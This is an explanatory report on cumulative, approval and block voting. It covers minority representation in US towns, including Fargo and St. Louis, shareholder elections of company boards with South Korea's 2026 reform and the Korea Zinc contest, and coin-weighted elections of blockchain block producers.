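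The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave minorities a way to challenge these arrangements in court. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down several of North Carolina's multi-member legislative districts because they discriminated against Black voters. The usual remedy was to draw single-member districts, some with a minority population large enough to elect its own candidate. This became harder after *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), in which the court ruled against racial gerrymandering.

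Single-member districts also help only a minority that lives close together. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of a town with five seats. If its members all live in one neighbourhood, a single district can give them a seat. If they are spread evenly across the town, they are 20 percent of every possible district and win no seats. Cumulative voting gives them a seat in either case, because 20 percent is above the threshold wherever the voters live. The court also doesn't have to decide who belongs to the minority, since any large enough group can use its votes the same way.

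Dozens of local governments now use cumulative voting, often because a court imposed it after a voting-rights lawsuit.

### What happened in those places

Casella and colleagues summarise the research on these local governments. Pildes and Donoghue (1995), in *Cumulative Voting in the United States*, linked cumulative voting to more public goods for minority communities. Bowler, Donovan and Brockington (2003), in *Electoral Reform and Minority Representation*, found that it was associated with more elected minority officials. In an earlier study, the same three researchers compared places that used cumulative voting with similar places that held ordinary at-large elections. Minority turnout was consistently about 5 percent higher under cumulative voting.

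These places didn't adopt cumulative voting at random, which makes its effects hard to isolate. A lawsuit needs plaintiffs, lawyers and money, and a minority that can organise one can probably also register voters and recruit candidates. Its turnout might have risen under any rule. Matching towns by size or income doesn't solve this if one town had an active civil rights organisation and the other did not. Changes in public goods are also hard to attribute to the voting rule, because a council that has just lost a lawsuit has other reasons to pave roads in the neighbourhoods that sued it.

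The finding about elected officials is better supported, because a group above the threshold that concentrates its votes must win a seat regardless of other conditions in the town. The field studies show that minorities in these places concentrated their votes often enough to win more seats.

Turnout matters because the threshold is a share of the votes, not of the population. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of a town's eligible voters, and 40 percent of them vote, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. The minority then casts 14.3 percent of the votes, too few to be sure of one of five seats. A 5 percent increase, as in the matched comparison, would raise its turnout from 40 to 42 percent and its share of the votes to 14.9 percent, still below the 16.7 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would take a turnout of 48 percent. An increase of the size found in the matched comparison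 would therefore make a difference only to a group already close to the threshold.

### An experiment on turnout

Casella and colleagues conducted a laboratory experiment, published in 2023, to separate the effect of the voting rule from that of activism. They ran it online between August and October 2020 with 208 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each election, a majority of four voters faced a minority of two or three, with either two or four seats to fill. Participants played 15 rounds under block voting and 15 under cumulative voting for each number of seats.

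Each member of a party received 400 points if the party won every seat and 200 if it won half, whether or not that member had voted. Voting cost a random amount between 0 and 100, which only the voter knew. Participants decided only whether to vote. A computer divided their votes equally among their party's candidates, and the researchers had set the number of candidates in advance at the level that was best in theory.

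In the two-seat elections with four majority voters and two minority voters, the majority had two candidates under cumulative voting and the minority had one. Each minority voter gave both votes to the minority candidate, while each majority voter gave one vote to each majority candidate. If both minority voters turned out, their candidate received four votes. The majority could then win both seats only if all four of its members voted and the three-way tie was broken in its favor. Under block voting, three majority voters would have been enough to win both seats.

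Majority voters also had less to gain from turning out under cumulative voting. Under block voting, both seats were at stake, worth 400 points in total. Under cumulative voting, three candidates competed for two seats, so the majority was practically certain to win one, and only the other, worth 200 points, was in doubt. The theory therefore predicted that many majority voters would stay home. The table gives the predictions as percentages, first for block voting and then for cumulative voting.

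| Size of minority | Seats | Minority turnout | Majority turnout | Minority's share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 54 → 67 | 66 → 30 | 11 → 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 53 → 42 | 66 → 30 | 11 → 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 56 → 49 | 79 → 27 | 12 → 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 56 → 53 | 79 → 54 | 12 → 42 |

In three of the four cases, the theory predicted that cumulative voting would reduce minority turnout, but by less than it reduced majority turnout. The minority's predicted share of seats hardly depends on its size. If voting were free and everybody voted, size would matter more under cumulative voting. A minority of three could expect half the seats, while a minority of two could expect a third of the seats in a two-seat election and a quarter in a four-seat election.

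The next table compares the predicted change from block to cumulative voting with the change observed in the experiment, in percentage points. The observed changes come from regressions by Casella and colleagues.

| Size of minority | Seats | Minority turnout: predicted, observed | Majority turnout: predicted, observed | Minority's share of seats: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +13, +24 | −36, +1 | +31, +16 |
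| 2 | 4 | −11, +15 | −36, +3 | +27, +20 |
| 3 | 2 | −7, +9 | −52, −13 | +30, +20 |
| 3 | 4 | −3, +7 | −25, −3 | +30, +22 |

Minority voters turned out more under cumulative voting in every case, including the three in which they were expected to turn out less. The minority also won more seats in every case, though always fewer than half.

Majority voters departed furthest from the theory. Their turnout barely changed, except when they faced a minority of three for two seats, and then it fell by only a quarter of the predicted amount. Because majority voters kept voting, the minority gained fewer seats than expected. When a minority of two competed for two seats, its share more than doubled, but the gain was only half the predicted one. Total turnout stayed roughly constant, although the theory predicted that it would fall.

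This departure from the theory is mostly good news for a town considering cumulative voting. In theory, much of the minority's gain came from a complacent majority, and a real majority might not be complacent. The minority in the experiment gained seats even when the majority kept voting.

Casella and colleagues also looked for signs that cumulative voting confused people. A participant who votes when voting costs 60 should also vote when it costs 30. Three-quarters of participants broke this pattern at most once in 15 rounds, and breaks were no more common under cumulative voting than under block voting. But participants never had to divide their own votes, which is the part of cumulative voting most likely to confuse people.

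The minority in the experiment also could not lose a seat by nominating too many candidates, which sometimes happened to parties in Illinois. The experiment therefore measures how cumulative voting affects a group whose leaders have already solved that problem. A minority without a party or a strong civic organisation might do much worse.

### When block voting can stand in for approval voting

The experiment compared cumulative voting with block voting and did not include approval voting. The comparison also applies to approval voting if there are two disciplined slates, each with as many candidates as there are seats. A voter who cares only about how many seats her side wins then approves her whole slate and nobody on the other, the same ballot she would cast under block voting.

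Block voting and approval voting begin to differ when voters want to support more candidates than there are seats. If a minority runs six candidates for four seats, a block voter has to leave out two of them, and the group may divide its votes. An approval voter can support all six. Approval voting also lets a majority voter support a minority candidate she likes without dropping one of her own.

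Gregor models whether voters would cross party lines if they had a reason to. Four candidates compete for two seats, with one strong and one weak candidate on each of the left and the right. Voters care most about ideology but also prefer strong candidates. A left-wing voter might value the strong left candidate at 3, the weak left candidate at 2, the strong right candidate at 1 and the weak right candidate at 0.

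Under block voting, each group votes for its own two candidates. The larger group wins both seats, so its weak candidate defeats the other side's strong one. Under approval voting, a left-wing voter could also approve the strong right-wing candidate to help him beat the weak right-wing candidate. But if everyone else supports only their own side, the two left-wing candidates have equal totals, and so do the two right-wing candidates. Her ballot then matters only when the two groups are nearly the same size and all four totals are close. In that case, an extra vote for the strong right-wing candidate could make the left lose a seat, so she approves only her own two candidates.

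Approval voting thus has the same equilibrium as block voting, in which the larger group wins every seat. Gregor found that this equilibrium exists regardless of the two groups' relative sizes and of how much more voters care about ideology than about quality. The model leaves out voters who care more about quality than ideology, and those who simply approve everyone they like. It best fits a polarised town, where a minority also most needs a seat of its own.

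Gregor wrote the paper to examine a different ballot, which the Czech financier Karel Janeček proposed in 2012. Each voter has two positive votes for different candidates and one negative vote. Suppose 60 voters are on the left and 40 on the right, and everyone votes for their own side's two candidates and against the other side's weak candidate. The strong left candidate gets 60 points, the strong right candidate 40, and the weak left candidate 60 − 40 = 20, so each side wins a seat.

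However, a majority this large can do better by splitting its negative votes equally between the two right-wing candidates. Each of them then has 40 − 30 = 10 points, and the left wins both seats. With this tactic, the majority needs more than four-sevenths of the voters to win both seats, compared with more than two-thirds under cumulative voting.

### Fargo's city commission

Fargo, North Dakota's largest city, adopted approval voting through a 2018 ballot initiative. Candidates had been winning city commission seats with small shares of the vote in crowded races, according to the Marshall Independent article *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025). The city used the rule to elect its mayor and, two at a time, its four other commissioners.

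| Year | Rule | Average votes per ballot | Support for the two winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Block voting | 1.6 | |
| 2020 | Approval voting | 1.8 | 44% and 42% |
| 2022 | Approval voting | 2.9 | both below 50% |
| 2024 | Approval voting | 2.2 | 46% and 45% |
| 2026 | Block voting | about 1.8 | about 31% and 30% |

The figures for 2018 and 2020 come from *Fargo's first approval voting election results and voter experience*, and those for 2022 come from *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly*. Both are by the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. The 2024 figures come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024). The 2026 percentages are approximate because they divide each winner's votes, taken from *North Dakota Election Results*, by the 21,627 votes cast for mayor on the same day.

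approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020) gives higher figures for the 2020 election, with 55 percent for John Strand and 53 percent for Arlette Preston, the two winners, and 2.3 approvals per ballot. These figures are wrong. Institut H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* reports that no candidate reached 50 percent. The difference would be explained if approval.vote had the right vote totals but left about a fifth of the ballots out of its ballot count.

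In Fargo's 2020 election, the average voter approved fewer than two candidates, the limit under block voting. In 2022 and 2024, the average was more than two. The 2024 winners had support from a larger share of voters than the 2026 winners, who were elected after the city returned to block voting. Different candidates ran each year, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference. Part of the difference is automatic, because approval ballots let voters support more candidates, which raises the percentages of both winners and losers.

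Fargo's elections provide little evidence about whether approval voting shuts out minorities. If a cohesive majority had approved the same two candidates, both would have finished above 50 percent, but no commission candidate did so in any of the three elections. Minority voters therefore never faced a majority slate, and the published totals don't show how any particular group voted.

### Mayoral races and bullet voting

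In Fargo's 2022 mayoral election, with only one office to fill, many voters approved only one candidate. Approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) lists 23,923 approvals on 15,090 ballots, or 1.59 per ballot. The incumbent, Timothy Mahoney, won with 65 percent approval, and Preston came second with 32 percent.

If every ballot has at least one approval, an average of 1.59 approvals per ballot means that at least 41 percent of voters cast bullet votes, approving only one candidate. This is because, if a share b of ballots has exactly one approval and the rest have at least two, the average is at least b + 2(1 − b), or 2 − b. The share of bullet votes was higher than 41 percent if some voters approved three or more candidates, and one opinion poll estimated it at 60 percent.

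St. Louis uses approval voting in a nonpartisan primary, and the two leading candidates go on to a runoff. approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) gives these results for the first mayoral primary under the system:

| Candidate | Approval |
|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57.0% |
| Cara Spencer | 46.4% |
| Lewis Reed | 38.6% |
| Andrew Jones | 14.4% |

Voters approved an average of 1.56 candidates per ballot, so at least 44 percent approved only one candidate. Tishaura Jones won the runoff and became St. Louis's first Black woman mayor.

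Widespread bullet voting, where voters approve a single candidate, may only mean that many people liked just one, though critics take it as evidence that approval voting has turned back into plurality. Fishburn and Brams calculated that approving one of three serious candidates is just as effective as approving two. Voters who approve more than one candidate still matter. In St. Louis, approvals beyond one per ballot came to about 25,000, while roughly 4,700 votes separated Jones and Spencer.

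### Where the two cities stand in 2026

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) bans approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections for every local, state and federal office, and voids any city ordinance that conflicts with the ban. The bill passed 75 to 16 in the House and 38 to 8 in the Senate, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it in April 2025. The bill's definitions do not cover cumulative voting.

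Armstrong's predecessor, Doug Burgum, had vetoed an earlier ban as an infringement on local control. The House voted to override the veto but the Senate did not, according to iNFOnews.ca's *North Dakota governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system*. Mahoney said that the people of Fargo liked approval voting but that the city would accept the legislature's decision. In June 2026, Fargo elected a mayor and two commissioners without approval voting.

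In November 2024, Missouri also restricted alternative ballots through a constitutional amendment that limits each voter to one vote per issue or open seat (Ballotpedia, *Missouri Amendment 7, Require Citizenship to Vote and Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting Amendment*). The amendment exempts nonpartisan elections in any city that, as of November 5, 2024, already had an ordinance allowing more votes. This exemption lets St. Louis keep approval voting (KCUR, 2024), which 68 percent of its voters had supported (News-Press NOW).

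Missouri passed another broad election law in 2026, described in Ballotpedia's *Missouri enacts omnibus election bill, three others in 2026 session* (2026), but an ordinary law can't remove an exemption in the state constitution. The city can still repeal the system itself, and its aldermen threatened to do so in 2022.

### Broad appeal or a guaranteed seat

The best argument that approval voting helps minorities comes from elections for a single office. In St. Louis's 2017 mayoral contest, 68 percent of voters chose Black candidates, but they split their votes among several, and Lyda Krewson, who is white, won. The Center for Election Science's *St. Louis success* presents Jones's 2021 victory as the remedy. Under approval voting, supporters of one Black candidate could also approve another.

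The 2021 totals don't prove that the rule changed the winner. They don't show each voter's first choice, so Jones might have won under plurality too. But the argument is sound, and cumulative voting isn't an alternative here because with one seat it works much like plurality.

Approval voting's protection against vote splitting is less useful when an election fills several seats. In a three-seat election under cumulative voting, a minority of 30 percent can lose its seat if it divides its votes between two candidates. Under approval voting, the minority can support both candidates without reducing either one's total, but each gets only 30 percent, and a cohesive majority's three candidates win all the seats with 70 percent each.

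To win a seat against a united majority under approval voting, a minority candidate needs many of the majority's own voters to approve her as well. If the minority has a share s of the electorate and everybody in the majority approves the full majority slate, she needs approval from more than

(1 − 2s) / (1 − s)

of the majority's voters.

| Minority's share of voters | Share of majority voters she also needs |
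|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 45% | 18% |

A candidate who can do this has broad appeal. A minority of 45 percent may well find one, but a minority of 20 percent will find it much harder, especially in the polarised places where voting-rights lawsuits begin.

Cumulative voting can also reward broad appeal. With three seats, a minority of 20 percent falls short of the 25 percent threshold. If there are 100 voters with three votes each, the minority can give its candidate 60 votes, and the majority can give each of its three candidates 80. If 16 of the 80 majority voters each move one vote to the minority candidate, taking those votes evenly from the three majority candidates, she wins a seat with 76 votes because the weakest majority candidate has no more than 75. Under approval voting, she would need approvals from 61 of the 80 majority voters. But under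 cumulative voting each of the 16 has to take a vote away from their own side, while an approval voter can add an approval without removing one, so fewer people may be willing to do it.

Approval voting does better for minority candidates when the majority is divided. A minority candidate without a bloc behind her can then reach the top two or three by raising money, campaigning across town and avoiding enemies. *The vote Package* cites one author's experience of approval voting working well in elections with several seats, many little-known candidates and no slates. Fargo's commission races looked more like this than like a contest between two blocs.

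A minority can also influence an approval voting election without electing one of its own. In 2024, Strand won Fargo's second seat with 44.5 percent to Al Carlson's 38.9, a gap of about 830 votes. If roughly 415 of Strand's supporters had approved Carlson instead, the two would have tied. A candidate in a race that close has good reason to listen to a group that makes up 3 percent of the voters. But she has little reason to do so if a disciplined majority will elect her regardless, and such a majority can also keep the minority from winning a seat.

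Even if a minority is guaranteed a seat, the council majority can outvote its member on everything. Casella and colleagues assume that every seat is worth the same, on the grounds that any representation has value. A minority member can ask questions, see documents and put motions to a vote, but on a five-seat council the other four members still control the budget. Some minorities might rather have three or four members who fear losing their votes than one member of their own.

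That choice is available only where some majority voters might change how they vote. In a town that has voted along racial lines for decades, approval voting leaves a minority with neither seats nor influence, unless the town counts the approvals proportionally. Cumulative voting at least gives the minority a seat. Where state law allows, a city could use both rules, electing its mayor by approval voting, so that similar candidates don't split a group's votes, and its council by cumulative voting.

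## Shareholder elections of company boards

The majority that can win every seat on a company board may be one person who owns 51 percent of the shares, whereas in a town council election it is a group of voters.

Companies usually elect directors by straight voting. Each share carries one vote per open seat, and a shareholder can give each nominee at most one vote per share. This is block voting with votes allotted by share instead of by person, and the arithmetic is the same as for approval voting when voters can approve at most as many candidates as there are seats (v = n). *Cumulative Voting*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a shareholder with 500 shares when four seats are open. Under straight voting, she has 2,000 votes but can give each nominee only 500. Under cumulative voting, she can give all 2,000 to one nominee or 1,000 to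 each of two.

Suppose one other shareholder owns the company's remaining 1,500 shares. Under straight voting, he gives 1,500 votes to each of four nominees and wins every seat. He would still win them all if he had 1,001 shares and she had 999. Under cumulative voting, he has 6,000 votes, and she can put her 2,000 on a single nominee. To defeat that nominee, he would need more than 2,000 votes for each of his four, or more than 8,000 in total, so he wins three seats and she wins one.

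### Boards with an even number of seats

A majority owner can also lose control of the board under cumulative voting. If two shareholders hold 60 and 40 shares, as in an earlier example, five nominees can tie for four seats. *An Unexpected Impasse* cites the 1958 California case In re Jamison Steel Corp. as proof that such a deadlock can happen.

Cumulative voting can produce a deadlocked board across a wide range of shareholdings, although only an exact tie stops the election. With four seats, a shareholder needs more than 60 percent of the votes to be sure of electing three directors. If two shareholders own all the shares, each with between 40 and 60 percent, each can elect two directors. A shareholder with 59 percent would win all four seats under straight voting but is not guaranteed a majority of the board under cumulative voting. With five seats, any share above half guarantees her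 three.

Cumulative voting is sure to preserve the majority's control and prevent a stalemate only if the company elects an odd number of directors at a time. FairVote, which supports cumulative voting, overlooks this condition. Its *Cumulative Voting for Corporate Boards* argues that the rule can't create a stalemate because it preserves the majority's right to control the company.

### Staggered and smaller boards

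A majority can weaken cumulative voting without abolishing it by having the company fill fewer seats at a time, which raises the threshold of exclusion. If shareholders elect all nine directors every year, the threshold is 10 percent. If directors serve three-year terms and three seats come up each year, the threshold is 25 percent. The table shows how many seats a shareholder can be sure of under each arrangement.

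| Share of votes | Nine seats filled together | Three seats a year, after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1 | 0 |
| 24% | 2 | 0 |
| 26% | 2 | 3 |
| 49% | 4 | 3 |
| 51% | 5 | 6 |
| 76% | 7 | 9 |

A staggered board shuts out a holder of 24 percent, but it helps a holder of 26 percent, who wins one of the three seats every year. A majority therefore has to consider the size of its opponents' holdings before staggering the board. If the company fills only one seat at a time, the threshold is one half and cumulative voting makes no difference.

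A smaller board has a similar effect. Cutting the board from nine seats to five raises the threshold for winning one seat from 10 percent to 16.7 percent. Holding separate elections for different kinds of director also raises the threshold. If a company fills three executive seats and three outside seats on separate ballots, the threshold is 25 percent on each, compared with 14.3 percent when all six are filled together.

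### American law

In the early nineteenth century, many American corporations limited the votes of their largest shareholders. According to *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024), a legal history, the later shift to one vote per share partly served to protect wealthy investors from managers who collected small shareholders' proxies, or delegated votes. The change also weakened small shareholders, and cumulative voting spread from the 1870s to offset this. By 1900, a dozen states had written a right to cumulative voting into their constitutions. Delaware, New Jersey and New York, the most popular states for incorporation in the twentieth century, never embraced it.

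Most states now leave the choice to the company. FairVote's *State Statutory Provisions on Cumulative Voting in Board Elections of For-Profit Corporations* lists the laws in force in about 2004:

| Rule for newly formed companies | States |
|---|---|
| Required | Arizona, Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota, West Virginia |
| Required unless the company's shares trade publicly | California, Hawaii |
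| Applies unless the company opts out | Alaska, Illinois, Minnesota, Montana, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Washington |
| Applies only if the company opts in | The other 35, including Delaware, New Jersey and New York |

A large company incorporated in Delaware has cumulative voting only if its charter provides for it. According to FairVote, companies that used it in the early 2000s included Sears, Hewlett-Packard and Toys "R" Us.

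Four of the states that let companies opt out of cumulative voting (Alaska, Minnesota, Montana and South Carolina) allowed minority shareholders to block an amendment eliminating it if the shares voted against the amendment were enough to elect one director. When nine directors are elected together, that takes just over 10 percent of the shares voted. As FairVote describes it, this veto applies to amendments that eliminate cumulative voting, so it would not seem to cover staggering the board, which only weakens cumulative voting.

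### South Korea's new requirement

South Korea introduced cumulative voting in 1998 but let companies exclude it in their articles of incorporation, and most listed companies did. Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*, a guide for lawyers, found that only three companies had used it to elect directors in the previous decade: KT&G, JB Financial Group and Korea Zinc.

Since September 10, 2026, South Korean listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) have no longer been able to opt out of cumulative voting. The Ministry of Justice counted 210 companies of that size at the end of 2025 in *기업의 결정에 주주의 다양한 시각을 더합니다* (2026). These companies must use cumulative voting only when qualified shareholders request it, according to Sodali's *The Illusion of Cumulative Voting in South Korea*.

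To explain the change, the ministry gave an example with three seats, a minority holder with 26 shares and a majority holder with 74. Under straight voting, the majority wins all three seats. Under cumulative voting, the minority puts all 78 of its votes on one nominee, while the majority divides its 222 into 100, 80 and 42 and loses a seat. The majority would also have lost a seat by dividing its votes evenly, because 74 votes for each nominee is less than 78. With 24 shares, the minority would have had only 72 votes and could have lost.

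The same reforms changed elections to the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts. Large companies must now elect at least two committee members separately from the other directors, up from one (Invest Korea, 2025). In these elections, the largest shareholder and its related parties together can vote no more than 3 percent of the shares. The cap resembles the limits on large shareholders in early American corporations, and it restricts a majority owner much more than cumulative voting does.

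Many companies prepared for the new law at their annual meetings in March 2026. They capped the size of their boards and made directors' terms more flexible so that fewer seats would come up for election at once, according to Shin & Kim's *[2026년 정기주주총회 리뷰] 제1호* (2026), a law firm's review of the season. Kim (2026), in *How is the first regular shareholders meeting season evaluated*, reports that Sustinvest, which advises investors how to vote, opposed proposals by 23 companies to reduce or newly limit the number of directors. Samsung Electronics changed its directors' terms from a fixed three years to "within three years", which makes it easier to spread out when their terms end. Shin & Kim found no company that had formally divided its board into groups with fixed terms.

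Some companies also had rules that put executive and outside directors on separate cumulative ballots. They removed these rules after the Ministry of Justice said that a cumulative vote must cover all candidates together. Earlier, in March 2025, KT&G's shareholders had voted to exclude the chief executive's seat from the cumulative vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT&G Approves Agenda to Exclude CEO from Cumulative Voting*.

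Hyosung Heavy Industries also wanted to lower the maximum size of its board, from 16 to nine. Shareholders rejected the proposal after the National Pension Service, the state pension fund, opposed it, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hyosung Heavy Industries' Board Size Reduction Plan Rejected at Shareholders' Meeting*. If the company had filled every permitted seat in one election, the lower maximum would have raised the threshold for one seat from 5.9 percent to 10 percent.

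Boards have shrunk little overall so far. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, counted 2,328 directors at large companies at the end of August 2026, 1.9 percent fewer than a year earlier, although LS Electric's board went from nine to five. A company that staggered its directors' terms but kept the same number of directors would not change these totals.

Regulators responded in November 2026 with a disclosure rule. Park (2026) reports in *Korea tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections* that a company that changes the size of its board or its directors' terms must explain why and say whether the change could affect cumulative voting. Companies can still make the change, but pension funds and other investors get more information before they vote.

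### The fight for Korea Zinc

Korea Zinc, a large smelting company, used cumulative voting before the law required it. Since 2024, its chairman, Choi Yun-beom, has been fighting for control against an alliance of Young Poong, the largest shareholder, and MBK Partners, a private equity firm.

Choi's side proposed cumulative voting at a meeting in January 2025. The Korea Times (2025) reported that observers saw the proposal as an attempt to keep the alliance's nominees off the board. This makes sense if the alliance expected to win a majority of the votes, because straight voting would then have given it every open seat. Cumulative voting protects whichever side has less than half the votes, even if that side runs the company. The proposal passed after the company refused to count the votes from Young Poong's stake of about 25 percent. The Supreme Court later held that restriction unlawful,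 as Lee (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rules Korea Zinc's SMC-based restriction of Young Poong's voting rights*.

In March 2025, Choi's side also won a vote to limit the board to 19 directors. According to The Asia Business Daily, this blocked the alliance's plan to add 17 directors of its own. The two sides have since divided the seats in three cumulative elections. The last column of the table gives the share of votes that would have guaranteed the alliance one more seat.

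| Election | Seats | Choi's side | Alliance | Share for one more alliance seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 44.4% |
| March 2026 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| September 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 60% |

Before the March 2026 election, the two sides disagreed about how many of the six expiring board seats to fill. The alliance wanted to fill all six, while Choi's side wanted to fill five and keep one open for a separately elected audit committee member. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Zinc's 11-Hour Shareholders' Meeting Concludes* reports that the alliance expected a 3–3 split with six seats, while Choi's side expected to win 3–2 with five.

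One seat mattered so much because the alliance needed more than 50 percent of the votes to be sure of winning three seats if the company filled five, but only more than 42.9 percent if it filled six. The Investor's *Retail, foreign investors tip board vote despite stake disadvantage* puts the alliance's stake at about 41.1 percent and that of Choi and his allies at 37.9 percent. With six seats, the alliance's own shares would have been enough if just over 4 percent of all shares had gone unvoted. With five, almost 18 percent would have had to go unvoted, or other shareholders would have had to support the alliance.

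Korea Zinc's shareholders in effect used approval voting to decide how many board seats to fill by cumulative voting. The proposal to fill five seats received 62.98 percent support and the proposal to fill six received 52.21 percent. Both had a majority, so the company adopted the more popular one. The two figures add up to more than 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of the votes supported both proposals.

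In the rest of the election, Choi's side concentrated its votes on three candidates, including one from a joint venture with the US government, and all three won, as it had calculated. Bizhankook's *"Chairman Choi Yun-beom Wins a Decisive Victory" Korea Zinc Defends Management Control* says that having fewer seats to fill had made it hard for the alliance to win a third. Under straight voting, the side with more than half the votes would have won all five seats.

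The count caused another dispute. Some foreign investors had used only part of their votes, and the company blamed local voting systems that couldn't handle cumulative ballots. Korea Zinc scaled these ballots up in proportion. Suppose an investor with 100 shares and 500 votes gave 100 votes to each of two nominees and left 300 unused. Each nominee would then receive 250. The alliance objected that the year before, the company had counted only the votes actually cast. Korea Zinc said the same candidates would have won either way, Bizhankook reports. In a closer election, the counting method could determine who wins a seat.

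By September 2026, the alliance had about 42.1 percent and Choi's side about 38.8 percent. With four vacancies, either side needed more than 60 percent of the votes to be sure of a third seat. Neither was close to that, and each won two seats. The main contest was for a separate seat on the audit committee, where the 3 percent cap applied. The cap left only 6.2 million eligible votes at the meeting, compared with 74.4 million votes in the cumulative election, which represented about 18.6 million shares at four votes per share. Both vote totals come from 설 (2026), *고려아연 감사위원 표 대결서 최윤범 측 승리…이사회 과반 유지*.

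The candidate from Choi's side won the audit seat with 81.8 percent support, compared with 27.9 percent for the alliance's candidate. Shareholders could again support both candidates. Bizhankook's *Choi Yun-beom Successfully Defends Korea Zinc Management* reports that the National Pension Service did so, and compares its vote to an abstention. Any approval ballot that supports every candidate has the same effect. Choi's side now has 12 directors and the alliance has seven. Nine directors' terms end in March 2027, which gives the two sides another chance to fight over the board (Park, 2026, *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*).

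### Protection for owners or conflict on the board

Supporters of cumulative voting argue that a minority director can question managers and obtain information that managers would otherwise keep from small shareholders. Opponents argue that every director should represent all shareholders, and that a director elected by a faction will serve that faction first. FairVote also reports the objection that the majority's directors may start meeting privately before board meetings, leaving the full board with less information. It replies that under straight voting the whole board may answer to only 51 percent of shareholders.

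Some Korean evidence favors the supporters' view. In a broker's report, *집중투표제 9월부터 의무화, 주주 추천 이사 확대는 피할 수 없는 흐름*, 엄 (2026) describes a company that improved shareholder returns and communication immediately after an activist investor's nominee joined its board through cumulative voting. This is one successful case from a report that urges investors to use the rule, and it doesn't show how often minority directors achieve such results or whether the activist's pressure would have worked without a board seat.

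The conflict between the two hostile groups on Korea Zinc's board began with a takeover bid in late 2024, before the company adopted cumulative voting. The rule brought that conflict onto the board, so the case is weaker evidence for the rule's opponents than it appears. Under straight voting, the losing side could still have gone to court and tried again at the next meeting, though the directors might have found it easier to work together.

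Researchers can use share prices to study more than one company at a time. *Cumulative Voting* (Bhagat and Brickley, 1984) examines the value of minority shareholders' voting rights. Studies in this field often use the event study method, which compares a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement predicted from the wider market. If investors value a voting right, the share price should fall when they learn that they may lose it.

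*Proxy Contests*, a later paper, used share prices to estimate what a vote is worth during a fight over board seats. Prices tended to rise when a contest began. They tended to fall after the record date, because anyone who bought a share after that date couldn't vote it in the contest. Both the rise and the fall were larger at companies with cumulative voting.

Contestants may pay more for shares under cumulative voting because it has more thresholds at which extra shares secure a seat. Under straight voting, extra shares matter to a contestant only if they might take her past half the votes. On a nine-seat board with cumulative voting, there is a threshold every ten percentage points, so a contestant with 38 percent can secure a fourth seat by acquiring a little more than 2 percent.

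This is good evidence that cumulative voting makes votes more valuable in a contest, but it doesn't show that minority directors improve companies. A contestant may pay more for votes because she expects to run the company better or because control would benefit her at other shareholders' expense.

Event studies can also underestimate the effect of a change that investors expect. In *Voting power in the proxy process*, Bhagat and Jefferis found evidence that anticipation weakens the price reaction to announcements of antitakeover amendments, which are charter changes that make a company harder to take over. The same problem would affect a study of cumulative voting. If investors expect a company to stagger its board, the price may fall before the announcement, and a study that looks only at the days around it will miss part of the loss.

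## Coin-weighted elections of blockchain committees

Coin holders vote in proportion to what they own, as shareholders do, but the committees they elect have powers that no company board has. Under delegated proof of stake, a method that some blockchains use to keep their ledgers, holders elect a few dozen block producers, who take turns recording transactions. If enough producers agree, they can also change the blockchain's rules, set their own pay, freeze an account, reverse a confirmed transaction or replace the private key that controls somebody's coins. In November 2018, 16 of the 21 producers on the blockchain EOSIO approved a new key for one account to settle a dispute over who owned it.

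### How holders elect a committee

To vote, a holder must first lock up coins, which she then can't sell for a few days or weeks. On Steem, a blockchain for social media, she gets them back in thirteen weekly instalments. The voting weight she gets for each locked coin varies. On TRON, one coin gives one unit of weight. On EOSIO, a coin counts for more if its holder has voted recently. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, estimate that locking up one coin on Steem gave 1,000,000 units of weight in the first week, compared with about 2,000 since December 2016. One early voter had 39 times the weight of a later voter who had locked up more than ten times as many coins.

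On EOSIO and Steem, a holder can vote directly or give all her voting weight to a proxy, who votes with it or passes it on to someone else. If a holder with 40 units chooses a proxy who has 10, the proxy votes with 50.

Li and colleagues give these rules for the three blockchains in their 2023 paper on takeovers:

| Blockchain | Elected seats (n) | Producers needed to change the rules (k) | Producers needed to block a change (n−k+1) | Voting rule |
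|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOSIO | 21 | 15 | 7 | Approval, up to 30 names |
| Steem | 20 | 17 | 4 | Approval, up to 30 names |
| TRON | 27 | 19 | 9 | Cumulative, up to 30 names |

Steem's committee has one more seat, which rotates among candidates outside the top 20. The calculations below leave it out.

### The takeover ratio on each blockchain

The takeover ratio is max(k, v) / max(n−k+1, v), where v is the cap. On EOSIO and Steem, v is 30, which is larger than both k and n−k+1. The ratio is therefore 30/30 = 1, so an attacker with as much weight as all the defenders together can take control. The ratio would reach its maximum if the cap fell to n−k+1.

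| Blockchain | Ratio under its own rule | Highest possible ratio | Largest cap that reaches it | Attacker's share of votes at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOSIO | 1 | 15/7 = 2.14 | 7 | 68% |
| Steem | 1 | 17/4 = 4.25 | 4 | 81% |
| TRON | 2.11 | 19/9 = 2.11 | 9 | 68% |

Steem has the highest potential ratio because a change needs 17 of its 20 elected producers, so defenders only have to hold four seats.

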